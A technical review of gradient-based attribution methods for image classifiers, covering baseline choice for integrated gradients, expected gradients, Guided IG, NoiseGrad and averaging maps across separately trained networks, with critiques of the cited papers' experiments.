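When Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, they knew that a black baseline gives black pixels no credit. The baseline is meant to represent absent features, so any pixel that matches it is treated as absent, even if it is part of the object, such as a black pixel on a whale.

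### What each baseline treats as missing

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. Each one implies a different idea of missing information:

| Baseline | What counts as missing | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One constant colour | Any departure from that colour | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance, with each value at whichever end of its range is further away | Nothing clear | The baseline contains a lot of information about the image |
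| Blurred copy of the image | Fine detail | Pixels that resemble their neighbours score low |
| Uniform noise | Each pixel's value, with all values equally likely | In any one draw, some pixels match the input by chance |
| Gaussian noise around the image | Each pixel's exact value | The same, and someone has to choose the noise level |
| Training images | Everything that distinguishes this image from the rest of the dataset | One image matches the input in places, and an average over many converges slowly |

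The choice of baseline can matter a lot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18 and scored the maps by adding and removing pixels. The average score was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image.

With a single noise image as the baseline, the scattered pixels that happen to match it score near zero, just as black pixels do with a black baseline. Averaging over many noise images removes these chance low scores. The user then has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single image. One reason to choose the training data, given by Sturmfels and colleagues, is that supervised learning already assumes that the inputs come from some distribution, and the training set is a sample from it.

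### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, named this average expected gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ]

The expectation is over a baseline b from the dataset and a number t, uniform between 0 and 1. A program estimates it as follows:

1. Draw one training example b and one value of t.
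2. Compute the gradient at the mixture b + t(x − b), a single point on the line from b to x.
3. Multiply each entry of the gradient by xᵢ − bᵢ.
4. Repeat k times and average the results.

It may seem wasteful to use each baseline for only one point, but this makes the best use of a fixed number of gradients. Suppose a program takes B baselines and P random points on each line. The sampling variance of a feature's score is

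V₁/B + V₂/(BP)

where V₁ is the variance of the integrated gradients between baselines, and V₂ is the average variance between points on the same line. With 200 gradients in total, the second term is the same however we divide them. The first term is 50 times smaller with 200 baselines and one point each than with 4 baselines and 50 points each.

The scores in the expected map add up to S(x) minus the average score of the baselines. This is a modified form of completeness, and it holds only approximately for a finite sample. On synthetic data with 60 features, Erion and colleagues found that the map had largely converged after 100 to 200 draws. On ImageNet, Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws and found that expected gradients still converged more slowly than integrated gradients with a single baseline. Erion and colleagues use the map as a penalty during training, so they wanted one quick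 enough to compute at every step.

Drawing baselines from the dataset also keeps an arbitrary change of units from altering the map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) considers the case where someone adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network so that its outputs stay the same. Integrated gradients then give the same map as before only for some choices of baseline, but expected gradients always do, because the baselines shift with the input and the constant cancels in x − b.

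### The linear case

For a linear model S = w·x, whose gradient is always w, integrated gradients from a baseline b are wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Averaging over baselines gives

EGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

where m is the mean baseline. The average over thousands of photographs is the same map that a single baseline, the mean photograph, would have given.

If the input changes by d, the new map is wᵢ(xᵢ + dᵢ − mᵢ), so feature i's attribution shifts by wᵢdᵢ. This shift is the same for every baseline, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Averaging replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a dataset, but the map remains exactly as sensitive to the input as before. In a linear model this sensitivity is correct, since wᵢdᵢ is how much the change in feature i altered the model's score.

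Averaging over baselines does not solve the black-pixel problem for linear models, because a pixel whose value equals the dataset mean scores zero, whatever its weight. This contradicts Erion and colleagues, who present expected gradients as a way to avoid forcing any particular pixel value to be unimportant. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the same effect with the mean as a single baseline. In a test on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, all the variables scored low around the centre of the system's range of states.

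The linear case also shows that expected gradients with Gaussian baselines around the image differ from the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input much more than the formulas suggest. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the two methods resemble each other, and suggest that SmoothGrad maps look smooth because the noise treats pixels as independent. But Gaussian baselines centred on the image have mean m = x, so for a linear model expected gradients give every pixel a score of zero, while this version of SmoothGrad gives wᵢxᵢ. Sturmfels and colleagues cut the noise off at the limits of the pixel range, which moves the mean away from x and keeps the scores from vanishing, but the difference between the methods remains large.

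As with SmoothGrad, making new random draws for each map adds some variation. Here two maps of the same image differ at pixel i by wᵢ times the difference between their two sample means. Suppose a pixel's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.25 over the dataset. With 200 draws per map, the sample means typically differ by 0.025, so the pixel's two attributions differ by as much as the score would change if the pixel changed by about 6 intensity levels out of 255. Using the same baselines for both maps removes this difference.

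### What changes in a nonlinear model

In a nonlinear model, the gradient depends on where the line from baseline to input runs, so the average of the maps over several baselines can differ from the map for the mean baseline. Take S = x² with baselines −1 and 1, and explain the input x = 0. Integrated gradients give 0 from the mean baseline, which is 0, but −1 from each of the two baselines. Expected gradients average over the two baselines and therefore give −1, a nonzero score for an input at the mean.

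Whether averaging steadies the map depends on interactions between features. For a smooth score, let z = b + t(x − b) be the mixed input and H the input Hessian. If feature j changes, the score of feature i changes at the rate

E[t(xᵢ − bᵢ)Hᵢⱼ(z)], plus E[∂S(z)/∂xᵢ] if i = j

The second expectation is the average gradient over all the lines, and in a linear model it is the weight wᵢ. The first expectation contains the curvature, which can have different signs for different baselines. When it does, averaging cancels some of the movement.

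Averaging over baselines has no such benefit in a model without interactions, S = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Expected gradients then give feature i a score of fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ(bᵢ), and only the first term, which doesn't depend on the baselines, changes with the input. Even with interactions, completeness means that when the input changes from x to x + d, the sum of the scores changes by S(x + d) − S(x), whichever baselines we use. Averaging can therefore affect only how that change is divided among the features.

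Averaging over baselines can make the ranking of variables less stable when they interact, as in the product x₁x₂. Integrated gradients from the baseline (b₁, b₂) give x₁ a score of (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂)/2. From (0, 0), the two variables tie at 0.55 each, both at (1.0, 1.1) and at (1.1, 1.0). When the scores are averaged over baselines drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂ get 0.40 and 0.45 at the first input but 0.45 and 0.40 at the second, so the ranking reverses between the two inputs.

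For a single unit S = g(w·x), Bhusal and colleagues' bound on the movement of integrated gradients grows with the distance from the input to the baseline. Averaging the bound over baselines replaces that distance with the average distance, which is never smaller than the distance to the mean baseline. The bound for expected gradients is therefore no tighter than the bound for integrated gradients from the mean baseline. The actual map may still be steadier, because the bound ignores cancellation. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) describes averaging over several baselines as a known and effective remedy for noise from rapidly varying gradients. However, reducing noise within one map does not guarantee less movement between the maps of two similar inputs.

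### Tests of expected gradients

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random scores on 18 benchmarks. They trained a model on 900 synthetic examples with 60 features and explained its predictions for 100 more. Some features came in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the label was a linear function of the features.

Each benchmark masks features in the order of their attributions and measures the effect on the model. The 18 versions combine three choices:

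- The program either keeps or removes the top-ranked features.
- It ranks features by positive, negative or absolute attributions.
- It replaces a masked feature with its mean, with a value from another example, or with an estimate from the remaining features.

Expected gradients scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 benchmarks, but the margins were small. For example, on the benchmark that keeps positive features and masks with the mean, expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667, plain gradients 0.096 and random scores 0.033. The lead was below 3 percent on 13 of the 17 benchmarks and reached 7 percent on one. On the remaining benchmark, integrated gradients scored 0.920 and expected gradients 0.919.

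Erion and colleagues give a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ for this result, which is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. But the 18 benchmarks use the same model, the same data and largely the same attributions, so they are far from independent and the p-value overstates the evidence. On a second synthetic dataset, with independent features, expected gradients came first on all 18 benchmarks, though two of the results were ties to three decimal places.

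The linear labels also limit what these benchmarks can show. If the trained model is close to linear, expected gradients are close to integrated gradients from the mean example. The benchmarks measure whether a map finds the features that matter to the model, so a good score is not evidence of how the map responds to a small change in the input.

Sturmfels and colleagues ran masking tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour or with blurred values, and recorded how quickly the score of the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. When the test replaced pixels with blurred values, the blurred baseline did as well as those two, which suggests that the test favours a baseline that represents missing information in the same way. In another version, they masked a box around the map's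 centre of mass, and all the baselines did about equally well, only slightly better than random noise. Sturmfels and colleagues didn't name a best baseline.

Planting a feature in the data gives clearer evidence. Sturmfels and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit. The network classified more than 99 percent of the images correctly, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the patch. Maps from an edge detector with some blurring looked more sensible to a person but missed the patch.

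### Should every baseline count equally?

Expected gradients give every sampled baseline the same weight. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that some baselines produce poor maps, which make the average worse. For each baseline, they compute the integrated gradients and mask pixels in order of attribution until the class score falls to half its original value. The fewer pixels this takes, the better the baseline. Its weight is inversely proportional to the number of pixels masked, so a baseline that needs 1,000 gets four times the weight of one that needs 4,000.

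They tested seven ImageNet-trained networks with two measures:

| Measure | Equal weights | Weighted | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score while masking top pixels, ResNet-101 (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.037 | 36% |
| Same, ViT-B/16 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 19% |
| Share of top pixels inside the object's outline, ResNet-101 (higher is better) | 0.391 | 0.463 | 19% |
| Same, ViT-B/16 | 0.387 | 0.409 | 6% |

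Weighting improved both measures on all seven networks. The masking result is partly circular, because the method chooses its weights with one masking test and is scored with another. Overlap with the object doesn't have this flaw, but it gives higher scores to maps that highlight what a person would point to, and a network may be using the background. Tran and colleagues call their weighting criterion a proxy and acknowledge that the extra model evaluations add computation.

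Their experiment is also weak evidence about expected gradients as Erion and colleagues defined them. It used six baselines, none of them a training image: a black image, a white image, one in the input's median colour, one in the average colour of its corners, and two of random noise. Poor baselines may distort an average over six artificial images more than an average over hundreds of photographs.

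Equal weights also make sense if the baselines represent what we would expect to see without this particular input, because the average should then reflect how often each baseline occurs in the data. Tran and colleagues' weights depend on the image, so the scores of two images are measured from different reference points. For a linear model, the weighted map is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ(x)), where the weighted mean of the baselines, m(x), changes with x. A small change d in the input can shift the baseline weights and so change the map by something other than wᵢdᵢ. Weighting therefore brings back some dependence on the baseline, which varies with the input.

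### Baselines drawn from other photographs

Another objection is that dataset baselines give credit to features that don't matter for the input being explained. A point between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the network may respond there to features that have no effect near the original image.

The product x₁x₂ shows how this happens. At the input (1, 0), changing x₁ has no effect, because x₂ is 0. From the baseline (0, 0), both variables score 0. From the baseline (0, 1), which might be another example in the dataset, x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores −0.5. The product is 0 at both the input and this baseline, so the two contributions in the map cancel.

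The evidence from image classifiers is indirect. *IG2* (2024) replaces the straight line with a path built from gradients and also averages over reference photographs. On ImageNet, references from unrelated classes helped the map cover the whole object but added noise. Expected gradients might behave differently from IG2. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) reports a related problem with microscope slides of tissue. A mean baseline tended to favour the most common class, and random samples made the map less informative when they came from the same class as the input. The paper therefore explains tumour slides using baselines from slides without tumours.

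One can reply that the attribution of 0.5 for x₁ is correct relative to the baselines, because raising x₁ does raise the output when x₂ is 1, as it is in the baseline. That effect should count if the user wants to know why this input scored differently from a typical one, but not if the user wants to know what matters near this input. Opposite-class baselines serve a third purpose, which is to explain why the network chose one class over the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats the baseline as an assumption that anyone publishing a map should state. Some evidence supports choosing baselines to fit the subject. *FRInGe* (2026) reports that, in particle physics, Bardhan and colleagues got more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events than by using a baseline of zeros.

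*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from the line between one initial reference and the input, rather than from other photographs. If the draws are uniform, the average is the usual integral with each gradient multiplied by t, the fraction of the way from the reference to the input, so points near the input count most. A black pixel still scores zero if the initial reference is black, because it stays black along the whole line.

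### Expected Grad-CAM

*Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) applies baseline averaging to Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer of an image classifier. Each feature map in that layer shows where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map's values, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. Because of saturation, an important pattern can get too little weight. An earlier variant used integrated gradients to compute the weights, but its fixed baseline meant it could still miss features that matched the baseline.

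Buono and colleagues compute the weights from differences between the input and sampled reference images, and smooth them with random noise. They report better results than other methods in this family on measures of faithfulness, robustness, complexity and localization. Because the method adds both baseline averaging and noise averaging, a comparison with ordinary Grad-CAM cannot show how much of the gain in robustness comes from the baselines.

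## Averaging over integration paths and over networks

Averaging over baselines varies the point where integration starts. The path from that point to the input is a separate choice. Some papers also use "path" for the route a computation takes through a network's weights. Perturbing the weights or retraining the network changes these paths. An average over integration paths explains one fixed network, whereas an average over weights or training runs explains a collection of networks.

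### Averaging over the order of the variables

For f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), raising the variables one at a time gives all the attribution to the variable raised last. Averaging over the two orders gives each variable an attribution of one half.

With n features there are n! orders. Averaging over all of them gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who join a coalition one at a time. Let Sᵢ⁺ be the score just after feature i changes from its baseline value to its input value, and Sᵢ⁻ the score just before. The attribution of feature i is

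φᵢ = average of (Sᵢ⁺ − Sᵢ⁻) over all n! orders

The formula needs no gradients, because the gradients along a step that changes only one feature add up to the change in the score. Using score differences also limits how fast the attributions can change with the input. If the gradient of S is never longer than L, moving the input by d changes each score by at most L‖d‖, so φᵢ changes by at most 2L‖d‖. The gradient map of a ReLU network, by contrast, can jump. The same bound holds for any single order, so it comes from using score differences, not from averaging.

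Integrated gradients also give x₁ and x₂ one half each here. The two methods differ on x₁x₂², where integrated gradients give 1/3 and 2/3 but the average over orders still gives one half each. The average stays the same because changing one variable at a time only compares inputs at which each variable is 0 or 1, and x₂² equals x₂ at those inputs.

Exact computation is infeasible for single pixels. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a single order for a 224 × 224 colour image takes 150,529 evaluations of the network. Programs therefore sample a few orders or group the pixels into segments.

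Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, define a feature's true attribution as its average over all possible paths, which they compare to the Shapley value. This definition is incomplete because averaging over infinitely many paths requires choosing how to weight them. For x₁x₂², equal weight on the two paths that change one variable at a time gives each variable one half, but full weight on the straight line gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

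### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues don't compute that average. Their method, Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG), builds a single path for each image and network. They found that on the straight line from a black baseline, the gradient can stay large long after the score has stopped rising. The large gradients also tend to point in similar directions at successive points, so they don't cancel, and irrelevant pixels end up with high scores. Guided IG tries to avoid such regions:

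1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient of the class score.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move these pixels towards their final values and leave the others alone.
4. Credit each moved pixel with its gradient times the distance it moved.
5. Repeat until every pixel matches the input.

The path can stray far from the straight line, through images unlike any in the training data. A user can limit this with anchors, points on the straight line that the path must pass through. Each step depends on the previous one, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel.

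When the path is adaptive, a small change in the input can switch the path and move all the credit from one variable to the other, as the product x₁x₂ shows. From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each variable 0.55, both at (1.0, 1.1) and at (1.1, 1.0). In Guided IG with very small steps, the variable with the larger total change immediately becomes the larger of the two. Its gradient is then the smaller one, so it reaches its final value first and gets no credit. All the credit therefore goes to x₁ at (1.0, 1.1) and to x₂ at (1.1, 1.0).

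Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Guided IG on closed loops, which are paths from an image back to itself. If a loop and its reverse count equally, their contributions cancel, so the true attribution is zero for every pixel. The team built 50 random loops for each of 200 ImageNet photographs. On three networks, the mean squared error of Guided IG was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower than that of integrated gradients. Some of this advantage is built into the test, because it favours small scores and Guided IG's path is meant to keep scores small.

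They also measured how well the maps separated the annotated object from the background. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the network | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
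| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors, with SmoothGrad | 0.795 | 0.685 | 0.645 |

On ordinary photographs, averaging over noisy inputs improved integrated gradients more than choosing a better path did. Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients or to unanchored Guided IG gave almost the same result on ImageNet, and Kapishnikov and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad and Guided IG remove the same noise. On the retinal photographs, where the signs of disease are small and scattered, SmoothGrad made the results much worse, and unanchored Guided IG scored below the edge detector.

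Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, measured how much the maps change when the input changes slightly, which none of the tests above did. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and six networks, with 50 random perturbations of each photograph. On a ResNet-101, the largest change in the map was 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.37 for Guided IG and 0.14 for SmoothGrad, and the order was the same on the other five networks. But these are absolute changes, which shrink if the whole map shrinks. When Myana and colleagues divided the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input, Guided IG was less stable than integrated gradients on four of the six networks.

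They also object that avoiding large gradients discards useful signal along with the noise. Consistent with this, Guided IG did worse than integrated gradients on all six networks in their experiments, both in a test that removes the top-ranked pixels and in one that restores them to a blurred image.

### Averaging over references near the input

Local Path Integration does average. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, start from the same estimate as expected gradients but draw the baselines, which they call references, from training images that the network treats much like the input:

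1. Run the network on all the training images and record the logits.
2. Group the images into a few neighbourhoods with similar logits, and divide each neighbourhood into smaller clusters.
3. Keep the image nearest the centre of each cluster, weighted by the cluster's share of the images.
4. For a new input, find its neighbourhood, draw 20 references from it, and average over them as in expected gradients, with one gradient for each reference.

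They want the map to be the same for all inputs in the same linear piece of the network. In their example, the gradient of a function of x₁ and x₂ is (1, 3) when both variables are at most 1, and (3, 1) when both are above 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) give (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the two variables reverses, although both inputs lie in the same piece, where x₁ has three times the effect of x₂.

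Taken literally, this aim would bring back the saturation problem. If every reference lay in the same linear piece as the input, the map would be wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), as for a linear model. In a flat piece w is zero, and so is the map. Yang and colleagues answer that enough nearby references will differ sufficiently from the input to represent missing features. Their neighbourhoods are in any case far larger than linear pieces. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they used nine neighbourhoods with a VGG-16 and seven with a ResNet-34.

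The comparison used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 20 gradients per map for each path method. The insertion score is higher when restoring the top-ranked pixels quickly recovers the class score, and the deletion score is lower when removing them quickly reduces it.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
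| Gradient map | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

In the deletion test on ResNet-34, the plain gradient map did much better than Yang and colleagues' method, although they write that their method consistently beats all the others. Its lead over expected gradients is also small on that network. Twenty draws are few for expected gradients, which converges slowly, and its score improved when Yang and colleagues used more.

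The tests don't cover small input changes. If an input is well inside a neighbourhood, a small change leaves the references the same, and averaging over them works as it does for expected gradients. At a border between neighbourhoods, a tiny change can replace the whole set of references.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* draws baselines from a single straight line and weights each gradient by t, the fraction of the way to the input. The paper models the gradient along the line as a smooth signal plus uncorrelated noise and derives a lower variance. Under that model, the variance falls to ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 of its former value. But a constant signal falls to ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2, while the standard deviation falls only to 0.58, so the signal-to-noise ratio gets slightly worse. The weighting helps only if the signal is concentrated near the input. The assumption of uncorrelated noise also conflicts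 with Kapishnikov and colleagues' finding that successive gradients have similar directions.

### Noisy weights

NoiseGrad, from Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, leaves the input alone and adds noise to the network. The program multiplies every trained weight by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. It computes the map A of the altered network, restores the weights, and repeats this M times:

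NG(x) = (1/M) × (A(x, W₁) + … + A(x, W_M))

where W₁ to W_M are the noisy sets of weights. Between 25 and 50 sets were enough in their experiments.

Bykov and colleagues got the idea from SmoothGrad's recommended noise level, which is high enough to make the network misclassify many noisy inputs. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly because some noisy copies land near the decision boundary, where the score is steepest. If so, moving the boundary towards the input should work as well as moving the input towards the boundary. In a single unit g(w·x), multiplying a weight by a random number changes the score exactly as multiplying its pixel by that number would, so a black pixel gets no noise. In a deep network, each first-layer unit has its own noise, and no single noisy image can reproduce the combined effect.

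This guess also gives a rule for choosing σ, which is to raise it until the network has lost about 5 percent of its accuracy above chance. A ten-class network with 98.5 percent accuracy would then fall to about 94 percent.

FusionGrad combines the two kinds of noise by averaging over, for example, ten noisy inputs for each of ten noisy networks. Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, and on ImageNet. They measured stability as the largest change in the map over ten small random perturbations of the input:

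| Map and dataset | No averaging | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, digits | 0.0763 | 0.0590 | 0.0224 | 0.0153 |
| Integrated gradients, digits | 0.0556 | 0.0585 | 0.0170 | 0.0179 |
| Gradient map, ImageNet | 0.0275 | 0.0178 | 0.0160 | 0.0036 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 0.0373 | 0.0084 | 0.0095 | 0.0036 |

Adding noise to the weights made maps more stable when the input changed, but its advantage over SmoothGrad mostly disappeared on ImageNet. Combining the two methods helped in three of the four cases. For GradientSHAP, which is related to expected gradients, SmoothGrad alone gave the most stable maps on ImageNet.

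The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. For gradient maps on the digits, the correlation between pixels' attribution scores and the drop in the class score when those pixels were masked rose from 0.341 without averaging to 0.347 with SmoothGrad, 0.364 with NoiseGrad and 0.370 with FusionGrad. For integrated gradients, the ImageNet values match those for the digits to four decimal places, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. NoiseGrad is also slower than SmoothGrad, because a network usually has more weights than an image has pixels. With a ResNet-18, it took about 7.5 times as long for gradient maps and twice as long for integrated gradients.

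Averaging the signed gradient maps of the noisy networks gives the exact gradient of their average score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar point about SmoothGrad, whose maps inherit the formal properties of the smoothed model. Bykov and colleagues used absolute values for their measurements. Taking absolute values before averaging generally produces a map that is not the gradient of any model.

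They describe the noisy networks as a crude sample from a Bayesian posterior (a probability distribution over weights that fit the data), and therefore as an infinite ensemble of models with different strategies. But every member is a perturbed copy of one trained network. A second training run might find weights far from all of them, and none of the paper's measures compares attribution maps from different training runs.

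### Separately trained networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, made that comparison. They trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, at a resolution of 128 × 128 pixels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the random choices made during training, and all reached between 87.4 and 89.1 percent accuracy on the validation images. For each image, Woerl and colleagues computed the 30 gradient maps and took the mean μ and the standard deviation s at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

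SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖s‖

The ratio of the part of the map that the networks shared to the part that varied between them averaged about 0.59 over the validation images, so the varying part was about 70 percent larger. In some hand-picked examples, the maps from two networks highlighted almost entirely different areas of the same photograph. The ratio did not depend on how well the networks predicted the image.

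The ratio is easier to picture as a similarity. Two independently trained networks have maps whose expected dot product is ‖μ‖² and whose expected squared length is ‖μ‖² + ‖s‖². Their cosine similarity is therefore roughly SNR²/(1 + SNR²). For the ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, this gives:

| Method | SNR | Approximate similarity of two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.13 |
| Gradient map | 0.589 | 0.26 |
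| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.681 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.695 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.363 | 0.85 |

Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients left the variation between networks as large as before. On a ResNet101, the ratio was even lower with SmoothGrad (0.470) than without it (0.577), though Woerl and colleagues computed the SmoothGrad figures on only 50 images. Averaging over noisy inputs removes fluctuations around one image in one network, but attribution maps from different training runs also differ in other ways.

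The Grad-CAM figures in the table need correcting, because Grad-CAM maps contain no negative scores and even unrelated maps therefore have a mean above zero. If every score were the absolute value of an independent normal draw, the ratio would be 1.32. The intermediate layer's figure is below this and the last layer's is well above it. Woerl and colleagues suggest last-layer Grad-CAM for those who can't train many networks.

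They trained 30 more networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent to check whether their fast training schedule had caused the low ratio. The ratio was 0.79, still below 1. In another comparison, giving all the networks the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830. If the mean map was equally long in both cases, sharing the starting weights removed about 30 percent of the variance. Most of the "initialization noise" in the title would then come from later random choices, such as which images go into each training batch.

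Woerl and colleagues trained smaller networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They varied the width from 4 to 128 filters and the depth from one to four convolutional layers, and trained 20 networks of each design. Extra depth lowered the ratio, and nonlinear layers lowered it sharply. Extra width raised it roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters, which they attribute to averaging over many computation paths inside a single network.

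Averaging over separate networks follows the same square-root rule. The mean of n independent maps keeps the shared part μ and divides the standard deviation of the rest by √n, so

SNR for n networks = √n × SNR for one network

With 50 networks the factor is about 7.1, and 0.59 becomes about 4.2. With 30 networks it becomes 3.2. The average maps of two separate groups of 50 networks would have a similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.26 for the maps of two single networks. A similarity of 0.9 would require groups of 26. Woerl and colleagues conclude that averaging over tens of networks removes the artefacts of training. A seventh of the variation still remains with 50 networks, but that is small enough for the maps to look alike. Averaging over 50 networks requires 50 training runs.

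### What an average over networks explains

The average map may not describe the deployed network. Suppose one network in 50 relies on a watermark in the corner of the image and its map gives the watermark a score of 1, while the other 49 networks ignore it. The watermark's average score is 0.02, which is too low to reveal the fault.

Woerl and colleagues have a different use in mind: a medical researcher might train a network to predict from tissue images whether a treatment will work, then use the maps to learn which features of the tissue matter. The network is only a tool here, so anything in the map that depends on its starting weights is a distraction. They say that the single network's own reasons do matter when someone is checking for leaked data or unfair decisions.

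Even for the medical researcher, averaging removes only one source of distortion. All the networks share an architecture, a training recipe and a dataset, so a misleading feature that they all learn will remain in the average however many networks are included. Woerl and colleagues did not average over architectures, partly because nobody knows which set of architectures is right.

If the user deploys the whole group and averages its class scores, however, the average gradient map is exactly the gradient map of the deployed model. For example, at the input (1, 1), the average map for x₁x₂ and x₁² is (1.5, 0.5), which is wrong for each function but right for their average, (x₁x₂ + x₁²)/2. The same holds for integrated gradients if every network uses the same baseline.

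The combined model's map can also change less than the individual networks' maps when the input changes. Going from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) changes the map of x₁x₂ by (−0.1, 0.1) and that of x₁² by (0.2, 0). The map of the combined function changes by only (0.05, 0.05), because the two changes partly cancel. Networks with the same curvature would not give this benefit. Woerl and colleagues did not measure how their averaged maps respond to a changed input. Anyone who deploys the group also has to run every network in it for each prediction.

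## The case for changing the model's training instead

The averages described so far don't change the predicting model unless a user deploys a whole group of networks. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is 5 for a photograph and −5 for a copy that looks identical. SmoothGrad may give that pixel a value near 0, although both gradients are correct, because brightening the pixel slightly raises the network's score for the first image and lowers it for the second. The averaged map makes the pixel look unimportant, even though ordinary camera noise can determine whether brightening it raises or lowers the score.

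Erion and colleagues object to smoothing maps after training because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and the smoothed map may not be faithful to that behaviour. If training could give the network a steadier gradient, the plain gradient map would be steadier too, and it would still describe the deployed model exactly. It would also need only one gradient computation per image, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 50.

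### Training on noisy inputs

Noise-based training adds fresh Gaussian noise e to each training input and keeps the label y. With squared error, the program minimises the average of (S(x + e) − y)². For small noise, S(x + e) is approximately S(x) + G·e + ½eᵀHe, where G is the gradient map and H the input Hessian. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives, up to terms in σ²,

E[(S(x + e) − y)²] ≈ (S(x) − y)² + σ²‖G(x)‖² + σ²(S(x) − y) × tr H

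where tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Christopher Bishop, who published this analysis in 1995, showed that the last term drops out near the optimum. There the score equals the average label for each input, so the errors S(x) − y cancel. This leaves the ordinary error plus σ² times the squared length of the gradient map.

The penalty therefore acts on the size of the gradient. Squared second derivatives, which measure how much the gradient changes between nearby inputs, appear only in terms of order σ⁴. A linear model's gradient map is the same for every input, so it needs no stabilising, but noise-based training still changes it. If the input has variance 1 and σ is 0.5, a weight that would have been 1 falls to 0.8.

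A lower slope limits how much a map can change, but only in absolute terms. If training halves every gradient, the maps change half as much but their scores are also half as large, so a heatmap that rescales its scores looks as unstable as before.

Noise-based training can also miss very rapid fluctuations. For any noise level, the expected loss splits exactly into two parts:

E[(S(x + e) − y)²] = (S_σ(x) − y)² + Var[S(x + e)]

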